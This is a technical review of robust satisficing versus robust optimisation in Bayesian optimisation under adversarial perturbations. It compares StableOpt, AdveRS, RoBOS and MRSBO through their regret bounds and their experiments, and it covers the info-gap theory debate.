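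### How the guarantees compare with StableOpt's

StableOpt also has a theorem, but the two bounds measure different things, so their sizes cannot be meaningfully compared.

| | StableOpt | AdveRS-1 | AdveRS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number the user must choose | Radius $r$ | Target $\tau$ | Target $\tau$ |
| Adversary during the search | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Benchmark | Best worst-case value at $r$ | $\tau-\kappa_\tau\varepsilon_t$, or $\tau$ with an extra term | $\tau$ |
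| What the bound covers | One final recommendation | Total loss over all rounds | Total loss over all rounds |
| Condition | $r$ is the true budget | Some decision reaches $\tau$ unperturbed | Some decision holds $\tau$ at every budget |

The benchmark matters most for what the user can conclude from the regret. A result with an adversarial regret of 0 may still fall short of the user's needs, and even when lenient regret is 0, a better result could have been available.

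Whether cumulative or final performance matters more depends on the application. AdveRS-1 and AdveRS-2 have to perform well while they learn, which suits a doctor who treats patients throughout. StableOpt only needs a good final answer, so it suits a simulator, where it can take any number of bad samples first.

The AdveRS theorems do not provide that last answer. Suppose the adversary in the example leaves design A alone for 1,000 rounds. Both algorithms keep playing A and collect about 10 each time, with no regret of either kind. They never sample A's steep sides, so they learn nothing about them. An engineer who then installed A permanently would have no assurance against the first large perturbation. StableOpt, searching at the right radius, would have sampled those sides itself.

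The two approaches come closer together if StableOpt's rule for choosing decisions faces the same real adversary. The proof that Bogunovic and colleagues gave carries over whenever the assumed radius $r$ is at least as large as the true budget. The real attack is then one of those that StableOpt prepared for, so in each round

$$V^*_r-f(x_t)\ \le\ 2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t),$$

where $V^*_r$ is the best worst-case value at radius $r$. The total shortfall below $V^*_r$ is at most $4\beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, the same expression as for AdveRS-2 but with $V^*_r$ as the target.

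A large enough radius in StableOpt gives a guarantee of the same strength as a low enough target in AdveRS-2. On the three hills with a true budget of 1.5, StableOpt with $r=1.5$ has a benchmark of 4, AdveRS-2 with a target of 3.5 has a benchmark of 3.5, and both lead to B. With $r=3$, StableOpt's benchmark falls to 2.5 and it leads to C. With a target of 5, AdveRS-2's condition fails and its theorem gives no guarantee, though it should still pick B. AdveRS-2 doesn't need the budget, but its proof doesn't make it more powerful than a robust optimiser given the true budget.

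### What the learner must still know

All these guarantees require a correct kernel and a valid limit $S$. If $S$ is too small, the confidence intervals may be too narrow to contain $f$, in which case every step above fails. The user cannot determine $S$ from the data, because a narrow spike between the sampled points could make the true norm much larger than an estimate based on the samples. Setting $S$ very high is safe but increases $\beta_t$, so the learner explores for longer.

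The learner also needs a distance. Saday and colleagues state their theorems for the kernel distance,

$$d_k(x,x')=\sqrt{k(x,x)-2k(x,x')+k(x',x')},$$

but run their experiments with the Euclidean one. The two can rank decisions quite differently. For a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1, points 0.5 apart have a kernel distance of 0.48 and points 3 apart have one of 1.41, and no two points are ever farther apart than $\sqrt2\approx1.414$. In this distance every remote perturbation is about equally large.

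On the three hills with a target of 3.5, the Euclidean fragilities of B and C are 1 and 0.44, so C is clearly better. In the kernel distance they are nearly equal, at 2.478 and 2.475. RS-2's ranking does not change, because with this kernel the kernel distance always rises with the Euclidean distance.

Most of the theory still holds despite the mismatch, because the proofs use the kernel distance only to show that $\kappa_\tau\le S$. With the Euclidean distance, AdveRS-2's bound and AdveRS-1's bound on robust satisficing regret hold as long as $\kappa_\tau$ is finite. AdveRS-1's lenient regret bound also holds, with $\kappa_\tau$ as the coefficient of the budgets, but the user can no longer compute it beforehand because $\kappa_\tau$ depends on the unknown $f$.

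The target must still be attainable, as when $f$ was known. Otherwise $\kappa_\tau$ is infinite, the robust satisficing benchmark is minus infinity for any positive budget, and the regret is 0 whatever the learner does. Saday and colleagues suggest that a user who is flexible about the target could lower it in each round to just below the highest lower confidence bound, which keeps it attainable with high probability.

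The hardest assumption to meet in practice may be that the learner sees where each perturbation ended up, which Kinnunen and colleagues call "perhaps unrealistic[]". If the adversary pushes A by one unit and the learner records the resulting 0 at A's own summit, the model will treat the summit as worthless. In the insulin example, somebody has to find out how much carbohydrate the patient really ate.

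Kinnunen and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the engineer controls the inputs exactly during the search and that perturbations begin only after deployment. Their method, MRSBO, looks for the same decision as AdveRS-2, the one with the largest critical radius. It draws many possible functions from the Gaussian process and, for each, finds this decision and its radius. It then samples $f$ at the point whose result should reveal most about that pair. MRSBO needs no budget and, unlike AdveRS-2, produces a final recommendation, but Kinnunen and colleagues prove no convergence guarantee or regret bound for it. AdveRS-2 can also run in this setting, but only if the user simulates the missing adversary, which requires a maximum perturbation size.

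## How do the two approaches compare in experiments?

The theorems for StableOpt and the AdveRS algorithms use different benchmarks, so only experiments can compare the methods directly. Three research groups have run relevant experiments, each to test its own satisficing method. Each group therefore chose the targets, the errors in the assumed radius and, in most cases, a score that suits its method.

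Saday and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison. An adversary perturbed every decision during the search, and they ran three versions of StableOpt, assuming the adversary's true budget, a smaller one and a larger one respectively. The main score was lenient regret, the total shortfall below the target, averaged over 100 runs.

### Right and wrong radii on a synthetic function

The first test used a modified version of the two-variable polynomial from StableOpt's original experiments, with a target of −10. The true perturbation budget was 0.5, and StableOpt was run with an assumed radius of 0.5, 0.25 or 2. At this budget, at least one decision can reach the target even under the worst perturbation, so the condition in AdveRS-2's theorem is met.

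AdveRS-2 consistently reached the target, and its average loss per round shrank, as the theorem predicts. When StableOpt was given either wrong radius, its total loss kept growing at a steady rate. AdveRS-1 did not always reach −10, but its loss was smaller than StableOpt's with a wrong radius.

The harm from using a wrong radius depends on the function. On the three hills, with a target of 5 and a true budget of 1, halving the radius to 0.5 does no harm because it still leads to B, which meets the target. Quadrupling the radius leads to C, which returns 3.5 and so falls 1.5 short in every round. On the polynomial, both errors cause lasting harm.

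A second experiment raised the true budget to 1.5, at which no decision can guarantee a value of −10. Every algorithm then accumulated regret at a steady rate, including StableOpt with the correct radius. The intermediate rule RS-G, with a power of 2, had the smallest regret. This suggests that the power is worth tuning, but a user would have to choose a good value without seeing the results.

All the methods started with a kernel that Saday and colleagues had fitted to 500 samples of the function, which is impossible when only a few samples can be taken. They therefore repeated the first experiment with an unsuitable kernel, a squared exponential with a length scale and variance of 1. AdveRS-2 still performed well, and AdveRS-1 still beat StableOpt with a wrong radius. This is reassuring because the theorems all assume a correct kernel, but the experiment tested only one wrong kernel on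 one function.

### The best radius changes with the target

The same paper includes a broader test on the polynomial, with five targets and five assumed radii between 0.10 and 2.00. The perturbations were drawn from the same normal distribution throughout. The table gives the average lenient regret, with StableOpt's assumed radius in brackets.

| Target | AdveRS-1 | AdveRS-2 | StableOpt, best radius | StableOpt, worst radius |
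|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.19 (1.52) | 0.50 (0.10) |
| −20 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.38 (1.52) | 2.01 (2.00) |
| −10 | 1.36 | 0.72 | 1.00 (1.05) | 6.75 (2.00) |
| 0 | 4.36 | 1.99 | 2.22 (0.10) | 15.75 (2.00) |
| 10 | 12.81 | 3.14 | 3.25 (0.10) | 25.72 (2.00) |

AdveRS-2 had the lowest regret at every target. Its advantage over StableOpt with the best of the five radii was between 3% and 28%, while StableOpt with the worst radius had roughly three to nine times as much regret as AdveRS-2. In this test, AdveRS-2 therefore mainly protects against a bad choice of radius. AdveRS-1 does not offer the same protection. At every target, StableOpt did better than AdveRS-1 with at least one radius, and at a target of 10, AdveRS-1 had almost four times the regret of StableOpt with a radius of 0.10.

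The best radius fell from 1.52 to 0.10 as the target rose, although the perturbations did not change. A cautious decision can reach a low target, but reaching a high target requires a decision with a high unperturbed result. So when the score is lenient regret, the size of the perturbations alone does not determine the best radius.

AdveRS-2 can adapt because it receives the target, which also determines the score. StableOpt receives no information about the target. The comparison is fair for a user who has a target and must guess the radius. It is less informative for a user who wants the highest possible result, because lenient regret ignores everything above the target. For example, on the three hills with a target of 3.5 and a budget of 0.2, RS-2 chooses B, which guarantees 6.6, while robust optimisation with the right radius chooses A, which guarantees 8. Both choices have a lenient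 regret of 0.

### Worst-case values across a range of budgets

Saday and colleagues also compared the decisions themselves, leaving out the learning. They took the choices that RS-1, RS-2 and robust optimisation make on the known polynomial and plotted each one's worst-case value as the budget grows. To summarise a curve in one number, they measured how far it lies below the target and added this up over all the budgets considered:

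$$\text{Area}(x)=\int_0^{E}\bigl(\tau-V_\varepsilon(x)\bigr)^+\,d\varepsilon,$$

where $E$ is the largest budget on the plot. A smaller area is better. Both satisficing choices had smaller areas than the robust optimisation choices. RS-2 held the target over a wider range of budgets, and RS-1 fell less far below it once the target was out of reach.

The curves are more informative than the area. At any given budget, robust optimisation with that radius has the highest worst-case value by definition, so no other decision's curve can lie above its curve there. The area doesn't show this, because it counts only shortfalls below the target and combines budgets that may be very unlikely.

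It also depends on where the plot ends. For the three hills with a target of 3.5, the areas are:

| Largest budget | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 25.11 | 18.81 | 12.25 |

B, which RS-2 selects, has the smallest area if the plot ends below a budget of 2.5, and C, which RS-1 selects, has the smallest if it ends above that. Anyone who uses the area to choose between the two rules therefore has to estimate how large the budget could be.

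### Insulin doses and a pendulum

The insulin test, in which patients misreport the carbohydrates in a meal, is closer to practice. The algorithm chooses a dose of up to 15 units, and a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration calculates the patient's blood glucose after the meal. A dose is better the closer it brings blood glucose to a desired level, and the target allows a deviation of 10 mg/dl.

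The patient's error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 32 grams. StableOpt was run with three assumed radii: a third of this standard deviation, the standard deviation itself and three times it. No algorithm's average loss shrank towards zero. StableOpt with the middle radius had the lowest lenient regret, and both AdveRS algorithms did better than StableOpt with either of the other radii.

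Normal errors have no upper limit, so none of these radii is a true budget. The most successful one covers only about 68% of the errors. A careful user who considered how wrong the patient could be might choose a radius of three standard deviations, which covers 99.7%, but this did worse than the AdveRS algorithms. It protects against misreports of up to 96 grams, which means allowing for meals very different from the one reported.

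In the pendulum test, the decision is four numbers that determine how a controller pushes a cart to keep a pendulum upright. Saday and colleagues simulated all 4,096 combinations of eight values for each number and rescaled the results to lie between −2 and 2. The target was 0, and each run lasted 250 rounds. AdveRS-2 had lower lenient regret than StableOpt, even when StableOpt was given the right radius. AdveRS-1 kept accumulating regret at a steady rate, but could still do better than StableOpt with a wrong radius.

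This is the strongest result for AdveRS-2, because its advantage here does not come from StableOpt lacking the correct budget. However, the text gives the adversary's budget as 2 and the figure's caption gives it as 2.5, so this holds only if the adversary and StableOpt used the same number. The larger wrong radius was three times the budget, or at least 6. If distance is in the units of the four numbers, a perturbation of that size can reach every setting from the centre of the range. Many decisions then have the same worst-case value and StableOpt cannot rank them, so beating it at that radius is not much of an achievement.

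### Shifts in the context

The 2025 algorithms developed out of RoBOS (Robust Bayesian Optimistic Satisficing), which Saday and colleagues introduced in 2023. RoBOS handles a context that the learner cannot control. In each round $t$, it receives a reference distribution for the context, chooses a decision, and then observes one context drawn from a true distribution that may differ from the reference. It aims for an average result under the true distribution that reaches the target.

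The size of the shift is the maximum mean discrepancy between the two distributions. If the vectors $w_t$ and $w^*_t$ list the reference and true probabilities of each context, it is

$$\varepsilon_t=\sqrt{(w^*_t-w_t)^\top \mathbf M\,(w^*_t-w_t)},$$

where $\mathbf M$ contains the kernel values between contexts. Moving a probability of 0.2 to a context whose kernel value with the old one is 0.5 gives a distance of 0.2. If the kernel value is 0.995, the distance is only 0.02, because the model treats the two contexts as nearly the same.

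RoBOS chooses decisions as AdveRS-1 does, except that its optimistic fragility is the largest shortfall in the average upper bound per unit of shift. With probability at least $1-\xi$, its regrets satisfy

$$R^{\mathrm{rs}}_T\le 4\beta_T\sqrt{T\bigl(2\gamma_T+2\log(12/\xi)\bigr)},$$

$$R^{\mathrm l}_T\le 4\beta_T\sqrt{T\bigl(2\gamma_T+2\log(12/\xi)\bigr)}+S'\sum_{t=1}^T\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $S'$ limits how much the average result of any decision can change per unit of shift. The bounds have the same form as those for AdveRS-1, with an allowance for the learner seeing only one random context per round, while the regret depends on the average over all contexts. At $\gamma_T=20$ and $\xi=0.05$, this allowance makes the first bound about 1.6 times as large for the same $\beta_T$.

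The extra term in the lenient bound is harmless in one case, when the true distribution never changes and the reference is the record of contexts seen so far. The shift then shrinks as the record grows, so the term contributes at most about $0.18S'$ per round after 10,000 rounds and $0.02S'$ after a million. This does not help against an adversary who keeps changing the distribution.

The main baseline in the experiments was DRBO, a distributionally robust algorithm from 2020. It chooses the decision with the best average result under the worst distribution within a radius $r$ of the reference distribution. The experiments also included two methods at opposite extremes, one that assumes the reference distribution is exactly right and one that optimises for the worst possible context.

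In the synthetic test, the reference distribution had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the true distribution had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. When DRBO assumed the exact size of this shift, it settled on the same decision as RoBOS. When it assumed a third or three times that size, it settled on two other decisions, and its lenient regret grew steadily over the 50 runs.

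Saday and colleagues set the target at 60% of the function's maximum, which only one solution reaches on this function. A method that chooses any other solution misses the target in every round. If the target had been low enough for several solutions to reach it, some of DRBO's wrong choices would still have reached it. Saday and colleagues varied both the target and the radius in a separate test, which measured average reward. RoBOS remained competitive with DRBO across a wide range of both, although with targets between 0.1 and 0.3 it gave up reward for more robustness than the target required.

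The insulin test by Saday and colleagues used much smaller errors than the later one. The average carbohydrate intake differed from the reference by at most 6 grams, and the safe range for blood glucose was 102.5 to 122.5 mg/dl. DRBO could do better than RoBOS when it received the exact size of the shift in each round, but RoBOS did better when DRBO received a third or three times that size. Saday and colleagues concede that DRBO can do better when a tight uncertainty set captures the shift, especially if the aim is the highest total reward.

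### A clean search before a perturbed deployment

The tests so far let the perturbation act while the algorithm is learning. MRSBO, the method of Kinnunen and colleagues, instead searches with unperturbed inputs for the decision $x^*$ with the largest critical radius $r^*$. It scores each possible sample by how much the result should reveal about that pair:

$$\alpha(x)=H(y\mid x,D)-\mathbb E_{(x^*,r^*)}\bigl[H(y\mid x,D,x^*,r^*)\bigr].$$

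Here $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, $y$ is the result of a sample at $x$, and $D$ is the data so far. To calculate the second term, MRSBO draws roughly 100 functions. For each one, it finds many points where the function equals the target, then picks the satisfactory decision whose nearest such point is as far away as possible. That distance is the critical radius. These steps take computing time but no new samples of $f$.

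If $x$ lies within $r^*$ of $x^*$, then $f(x)$ must reach the target, which rules out the lower part of the model's estimate. If $x$ lies outside, the pair gives no information about $f(x)$. MRSBO therefore samples near the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory decisions. Without noise, the largest possible value of $\alpha$ is about 0.35 where the estimate equals the target, 0.08 where it is two standard deviations above, and 0.03 where it is two below. AdveRS-2, by contrast, took most of its samples inside the satisfactory region.

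On a two-variable function with several peaks, both methods approached the right decision, but MRSBO was about ten times faster. Kinnunen and colleagues then ran five low-dimensional tasks with 20 samples per variable, repeating each 30 times. They scored each recommendation by how far its critical radius fell below the largest one. With a target of 3.5 on the three hills, recommending C would score $1.75-1=0.75$. The table gives the average scores for each task, including Branin, a standard two-variable test function. The last column is for an ordinary search for the maximum.

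| Task | Target | MRSBO | AdveRS-2 | StableOpt | Maximum search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | Low | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Branin | High | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Robot pushing | Low | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Robot pushing | High | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Three other functions | Low | 0.00 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Three other functions | High | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.03 |

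Kinnunen and colleagues' claim that MRSBO "vastly outperforms" the alternatives overstates its advantage over AdveRS-2. AdveRS-2 did better on Branin at both targets and on robot pushing at the higher target, but these differences are about the size of the standard errors (0.01 to 0.04), so the fairest reading is a tie on those two tasks. MRSBO was the most accurate on the other three functions, with AdveRS-2 never more than 0.02 behind.

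AdveRS-2 was also tested outside the setting Saday and colleagues designed it for, because a simulated adversary randomly moved its samples away from the points it had chosen. However, both AdveRS-2 and StableOpt had the advantage of being given $r^*$ itself as the size of the simulated perturbations.

Knowing $r^*$ should have made up for StableOpt's lack of a target. Some decision meets the target under every perturbation of size up to $r^*$, so the decision with the best worst-case value at $r^*$ must meet it too, and therefore has the largest possible critical radius. Yet StableOpt settled on the wrong peak of the two-variable function, which Kinnunen and colleagues attribute to its ignoring the target. The edges of the permitted region may explain part of the failure. Under their definition, a critical radius cannot extend past an edge, but StableOpt's simulated adversary cannot push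 a decision over one, so StableOpt treats decisions near an edge as safer than the definition does. Its poor scores are therefore evidence about how it searched in these tasks, not evidence that a max-min objective with the right radius leads to the wrong decision.

This study is more realistic than the AdveRS tests in one respect, because every method had to fit its kernel to the samples it collected, starting with five random ones. MRSBO can also be used with more variables. Kinnunen and colleagues tested it on a six-variable function, but compared it only with the ordinary maximum search, because AdveRS-2 and StableOpt both compared points on a grid, which is impractical with six variables. MRSBO did well when the target was low, but the ordinary search was more efficient when the target was close to the maximum, because almost every satisfactory decision was then near the highest point.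 No experiment has yet compared robust optimisation and robust satisficing on an unknown function with more than four variables.

### Portfolios and stock levels

Long and colleagues test problems with more variables, but the formula for the result is known and only its input data are uncertain. They also compare the methods by ordinary measures of cost and risk, which favour neither approach in advance.

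The first study divides money between ten simulated stocks. Stocks with higher average returns also carry more risk. The investor sets an upper limit on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, known as conditional value at risk. Both methods use 30 or 300 past returns and are tested on 10,000 new ones.

If the average return of one stock falls by a percentage point, the portfolio's average return falls by that point multiplied by the stock's share of the portfolio. The portfolio's fragility here therefore equals its largest share in any one stock. Robust satisficing minimises that share while still meeting the return target and the risk limit on past data. If the target is low enough, the answer is an equal split, with a fragility of 0.1.

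A portfolio simply fitted to 30 past returns, with a risk limit of 0.10, had a risk of 0.25 on new data. Long and colleagues varied the satisficing target and the robust radius and compared the resulting portfolios. For the same average return, the satisficing portfolios often had lower risk than the robust ones. Robust satisficing gave the better range of choices in five of the six settings. In the sixth, with 300 past returns and a loose risk limit, the two methods were about equal.

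The second study concerns 20 stores that share stock. A unit costs 10 if ordered in advance and 30 in an emergency, and moving it between stores costs twice the distance. Demand at each store averages 20 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the planner has only five past records of demand. For the same spending on advance orders, robust satisficing had lower total costs than robust optimisation, both on average and at the 90th and 95th percentiles. Long and colleagues found similar results when they raised the standard deviation to 12 and with other demand distributions.

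They report a standard error of between 1 and 5 for average total costs of about 5,000, and conclude that the improvement is statistically significant. But this error reflects only the 10,000 test cases, not how much the result would change with a different set of five records, which is the larger source of uncertainty for a planner with so little data. In both studies, the new data also come from the same distribution as the old, so the experiments test protection against having too few records. They do not test the harder problem of an adversary who departs from the record. Long and colleagues leave open that robust optimisation may do better on other problems.

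Both studies also compare whole ranges of targets and radii, whereas a user has to choose a single value. Robust satisficing seemed to make this choice easier. Its results changed smoothly with the target, while those of robust optimisation sometimes jumped after a small change in the radius and sometimes did not change at all. When Long and colleagues raised the largest possible demand at each store from 40 to more than 200, they had to plot radii up to 60 instead of 6 to show the useful ones. The useful targets, expressed as a multiple of the lowest cost on past data, barely changed and stayed within about 20% of that cost.

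## Does choosing a target avoid the problem of choosing a budget?

In the stock-level study by Long and colleagues, useful targets were easier to find than useful radii. But for any target, RS-2 produces a decision that robust optimisation would also produce at some assumed radius. Setting a target therefore also sets a radius, usually without the user knowing its value.

### The radius behind each target

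Suppose that $f$ is continuous and that decisions can vary continuously. For a target $\tau$, let $\hat x$ be the decision with the largest critical radius, and call that radius $\rho$. Now suppose some other decision $x'$ had a strictly better worst-case value at $\rho$:

$$V_\rho(x')>V_\rho(\hat x)\ge\tau.$$

Because $f$ is continuous, the worst-case value of $x'$ falls only slightly when the radius grows slightly. It would therefore still be at least $\tau$ at some radius above $\rho$, so $x'$ would have a larger critical radius than $\hat x$. That contradicts the choice of $\hat x$, so no such $x'$ exists, and $\hat x$ is a robust optimisation decision at radius $\rho$. The same argument applied to $\hat x$ shows that $V_\rho(\hat x)=\tau$. The target $\tau$ is therefore the best worst-case value that any decision attains at radius $\rho$.

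The match also holds in reverse wherever the best attainable value $V^*_r$ is still falling as $r$ grows. The robust decision at radius $r$ reaches the target $\tau=V^*_r$ under every perturbation up to $r$, and no decision can do so at a larger radius. Lowering the target from the maximum of $f$ therefore gives the same sequence of decisions as raising the assumed radius from 0. If the decisions form a grid, several may tie for the largest critical radius, and robust optimisation picks the one with the highest worst-case value.

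In the running example, RS-2 picks A for targets between 6.25 and 10, B between 3 and 6.25, and C between 0 and 3. If the true budget is 1, the best attainable worst-case value is 5, and three possible targets lead to these results:

| Target | RS-2 choice | Critical radius | Worst-case value at budget 1 | Loss against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | A | 0.2 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | B | 1 | 5 | 0 |
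| 2 | C | 4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Robust optimisation with assumed radii of 0.2, 1 and 4 has exactly the same losses, so by this measure a badly set target is as harmful as a badly set radius.

Whether 8 or 2 is a bad target depends on the user, though. A user who needs 8 cannot guarantee it at a budget of 1, and A is the only one of the three designs that can ever reach it. A user who needs only 2 gets it from C with 1.5 to spare. The losses in the table matter to a user who cares about the worst-case value itself and guessed the target.

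RS-2 does save the user from having to calculate the radius that matches a target. That calculation requires knowing $f$, so a learner cannot do it beforehand, but AdveRS-2 finds the matching decision as it learns. The correspondence between targets and radii also helps to explain why StableOpt's best radius fell as the target rose in the test by Saday and colleagues.

### When limiting the rate of loss gives a robust solution

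RS-1 minimises fragility instead of maximising the critical radius, so the argument above does not cover it. Kurtz and van Parys prove a related result for this kind of satisficing. Their $f(x,p)$ is a cost, so smaller is better and the target is an upper limit. It depends on a decision $x$ and an uncertain quantity $p$, for which the user has a prediction $p_0$. The satisficing solution minimises $k$ subject to

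$$f(x,p)\le\tau+k\,d(p_0,p)\quad\text{for every possible }p.$$

The theorem requires the set of decisions and the set of possible values of $p$ to be closed, bounded and convex. A set is convex if any mixture of two members is also a member. The cost must be continuous, convex in $x$ and concave in $p$, and the distance must be convex in $p$. The target must lie between the lowest cost at the prediction and the lowest cost the user could guarantee against every $p$. Under these conditions, if some decision has a finite $k$, at least one satisficing solution is also a robust solution for some radius.

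A graph of the satisficing solution's worst-case cost against the radius shows why. The curve must not rise above a straight line that starts at $\tau$ and rises by $k$ per unit of radius. In the simplest case, the curve bends downwards and touches the line at a single radius. If another decision had a lower worst-case cost at that radius, mixing a little of it into the solution would bring the curve below the line there and keep it below the line elsewhere, so a smaller $k$ would be enough. The satisficing solution must therefore have the lowest worst-case cost at the radius where its curve touches the line.

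Kurtz and van Parys illustrate this with a firm that places a hub to serve customers whose locations it can only predict. Each customer's cost is the squared distance to the hub. As the assumed radius grows, the robust hub moves from the average predicted location towards the centre of the whole region, which it reaches at a radius of 0.25. With a target 4% above the lowest predicted cost, the satisficing hub is in the same place as the robust hub for a radius of 0.1. A manager who accepts an extra 4% has therefore assumed that the distribution of customers will be within 0.1 of the prediction.

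Without those conditions, satisficing can pick a decision that robust optimisation would not pick at any radius. In one of their counterexamples, only three decisions are available, with worst-case costs of $2r$, $1+r$ and about $0.5+1.77r$ at radius $r$. The target is 0.5. The second decision misses it even when the prediction is correct. The first has a fragility of 2 and the third a fragility of 1.77, so satisficing picks the third. Robust optimisation picks the first at radii up to 1 and the second at larger radii, because those decisions have the lowest worst-case cost. The argument from the graph fails here because the user cannot mix the decisions.

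A second counterexample shows why the theorem guarantees only one matching solution. The cost is $(x-1)^2+p$, the prediction is $p_0=0$ and the target is 0.25. Robust optimisation chooses $x=1$ at every radius. Every $x$ between 0.5 and 1.5 meets the target at the prediction and has the same fragility of 1, so they all tie under satisficing. A solver may return $x=0.5$, which costs 0.25 more than $x=1$ for every $p$. A user can avoid this by choosing the tied solution with the lowest cost.

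A target can also have no solution. In the hub problem, the lowest possible $k$ grows with the size of the region, and if customers could be arbitrarily far away, no finite $k$ would work for any target.

### How much a mistaken target matters

If targets and radii lead to the same decisions, a target can still be the better setting to adjust, because an error in it may do less harm. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, examine this for a model that predicts a number $y_i$ from features $u_i$ with weights $w$. For the loss functions $L$ they consider, the distributionally robust and satisficing problems are

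$$\min_w\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(y_i-u_i\cdot w)+r\lVert w\rVert\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_w\ \lVert w\rVert\ \text{ subject to }\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(y_i-u_i\cdot w)\le\tau.$$

The first problem adds a penalty for large weights, and the solution to the second is the smallest weights with an acceptable loss on the training data. For each target, both problems give the same weights at some radius $r$.

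In their test, the weights that generated the data changed from 2 and −1 in training to 1.8 and −0.9 afterwards. The best radius was about 0.215, and the best target was about 1.285 times the lowest training loss. With these settings, the two methods had similar errors. When the settings were off by up to 15%, the mean squared error could rise to 0.30 for the robust method but only to 0.125 for satisficing. Li and colleagues conclude that the target needs less careful tuning than the radius.

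The size of this advantage depends on how we measure error in the target. The robust method stopped beating ordinary fitting at a radius 12% above the best one. Satisficing stopped beating it at a target of 1.4 times the lowest training loss. That target is 9% above the best one, but it allows 40% more loss above the minimum than the best target does.

In the running example, the user can make larger errors in the radius than in the target and still get B. At a true budget of 1, robust optimisation still picks B if the radius is 62% too low or almost twice as high as it should be. With a target of 5, RS-2 picks B only if the user sets the target less than 40% too low or less than 25% too high. Kurtz and van Parys also found satisficing sensitive to the target in their purchasing simulations, with targets from 20% to 100% above the lowest predicted cost. Different targets reproduced different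 robust solutions, and the right target could reproduce any point on the robust method's curve of average against worst cost. The evidence does not show that targets are easier to tune in general.

*From Optimization to Satisficing* (Ma, Lu and Long, 2026) compares robust optimisation with satisficing for a seller who does not know how much buyers are willing to pay. Both approaches lead to the same family of randomised prices. The paper gives a condition on the radius and the revenue target under which the prices are identical, but at other settings the results differ. In the simulations, satisficing worked particularly well when most buyers placed a low value on the product or when plentiful data justified a small radius. Robust optimisation did better in the other cases.

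### The dispute over info-gap theory

An older argument about info-gap theory concerns the same equivalence. In that theory, the user starts from an estimate of an unknown quantity and considers larger and larger sets of values around it. A decision's robustness is the size of the largest set in which every value gives an acceptable result. This size is the critical radius of RS-2, with the estimate in place of the unperturbed decision. Yakov Ben-Haim, the engineer who developed the theory, called it "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty".

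The mathematician Sniedovich (2007), in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty*, proves that it is a case of Wald's max-min rule. The proof lets the decision maker choose a radius $r$ together with the decision. For a perturbed decision, it reads

$$\max_{x\in X,\;r\ge0}\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta_r(x)}\ r\cdot\mathbf 1[f(x+\delta)\ge\tau]\;=\;\max_{x\in X}\varepsilon_\tau(x),$$

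where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The decision maker earns $r$ if every perturbation up to $r$ leaves the target intact, and nothing otherwise. With a target of 5, choosing B and a radius of 1 earns 1. Choosing B and a radius of 1.1 earns nothing, because the adversary can push the result down to 4.8. The best choice is therefore the decision with the largest critical radius.

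Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that max-min can always describe what a robust satisficer does, provided we assume the person believes in a suitable budget. He replies that people cannot choose their beliefs to suit the answer. Someone who believes that the budget is 1 and needs a result of 8 would choose B under max-min, although B never reaches 8. Under robust satisficing, the same person would choose A, which reaches 8 if the perturbation is 0.2 or less. Two people with the same belief about the budget can therefore make different choices.

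Both points are correct because they concern different objectives. Sniedovich's max-min problem maximises the protected radius, while Ben-Haim compares robust satisficing with a rule that maximises the worst result at a given radius. The proof refutes the claim that info-gap theory is radically new. It also counters a common argument for the theory, that max-min methods need a known worst case. Sniedovich's *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) points out that the equivalent max-min model gives the same results as the info-gap model and so needs no more information.

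Sniedovich's more serious objection is that info-gap analysis is local. In *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, he argues that its robustness measure is the radius of stability, an established measure of how far a system can move from a given point before it fails. If the estimate is little more than a guess, the true value may be far from it, and a decision's performance near the guess is little evidence of its performance at the true value. Ben-Haim answers that the sets usually grow without limit, and that the analysis does not assume the estimate is right but measures how wrong it can be before the decision fails.

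That reply does not fully meet the objection, because the larger sets have no effect once an option fails in a smaller one. Suppose one option misses the target only for errors between 1 and 1.01 and meets it for all others up to 1,000. A second option meets the target for errors up to 1.1 and misses it for all larger ones. Info-gap theory ranks the second option higher, although the first meets the target for almost all errors up to 1,000. Sniedovich makes the same objection in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso present robust satisficing as the choice with the widest range of satisfactory outcomes, and he replies that a local measure cannot find that choice. Sniedovich (2022) repeats the objection twelve years later in a review of another info-gap publication.

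The objection is weaker when an adversary perturbs the decision, because the starting point is then the decision the user chose rather than a guess. An adversary with a budget above 1.01 can also aim for the narrow band in which the first option fails, so the harmless perturbations beyond that band do not help to guarantee the target. The objection still applies fully when the perturbation is accidental and could be very large.

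### When it makes sense to start from a target

The best argument for targets is that people often know what result they need but know little about the adversary. Ben-Haim gives the examples of a break-even return and a level that the law or a stakeholder requires. Similarly, a doctor knows which blood glucose levels are safe without knowing how badly a patient will misjudge a meal. Such a target depends on the user's situation, so it stays the same when the adversary changes. The matching radius then measures how much protection is available at that target, which may not be enough.

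A target can be the better starting point even for someone who knows the budget. Ben-Haim cites "proxy theorems", which give conditions under which greater robustness also means a higher probability of success, and Ben-Haim (2012) says robust decisions are sometimes good probabilistic bets. On the three hills, for example, the result falls steadily with distance from a summit, so within its own hill a design reaches the target exactly when the perturbation is no larger than its critical radius. The design with the largest critical radius therefore has the highest probability of success, whatever the distribution of perturbation sizes.

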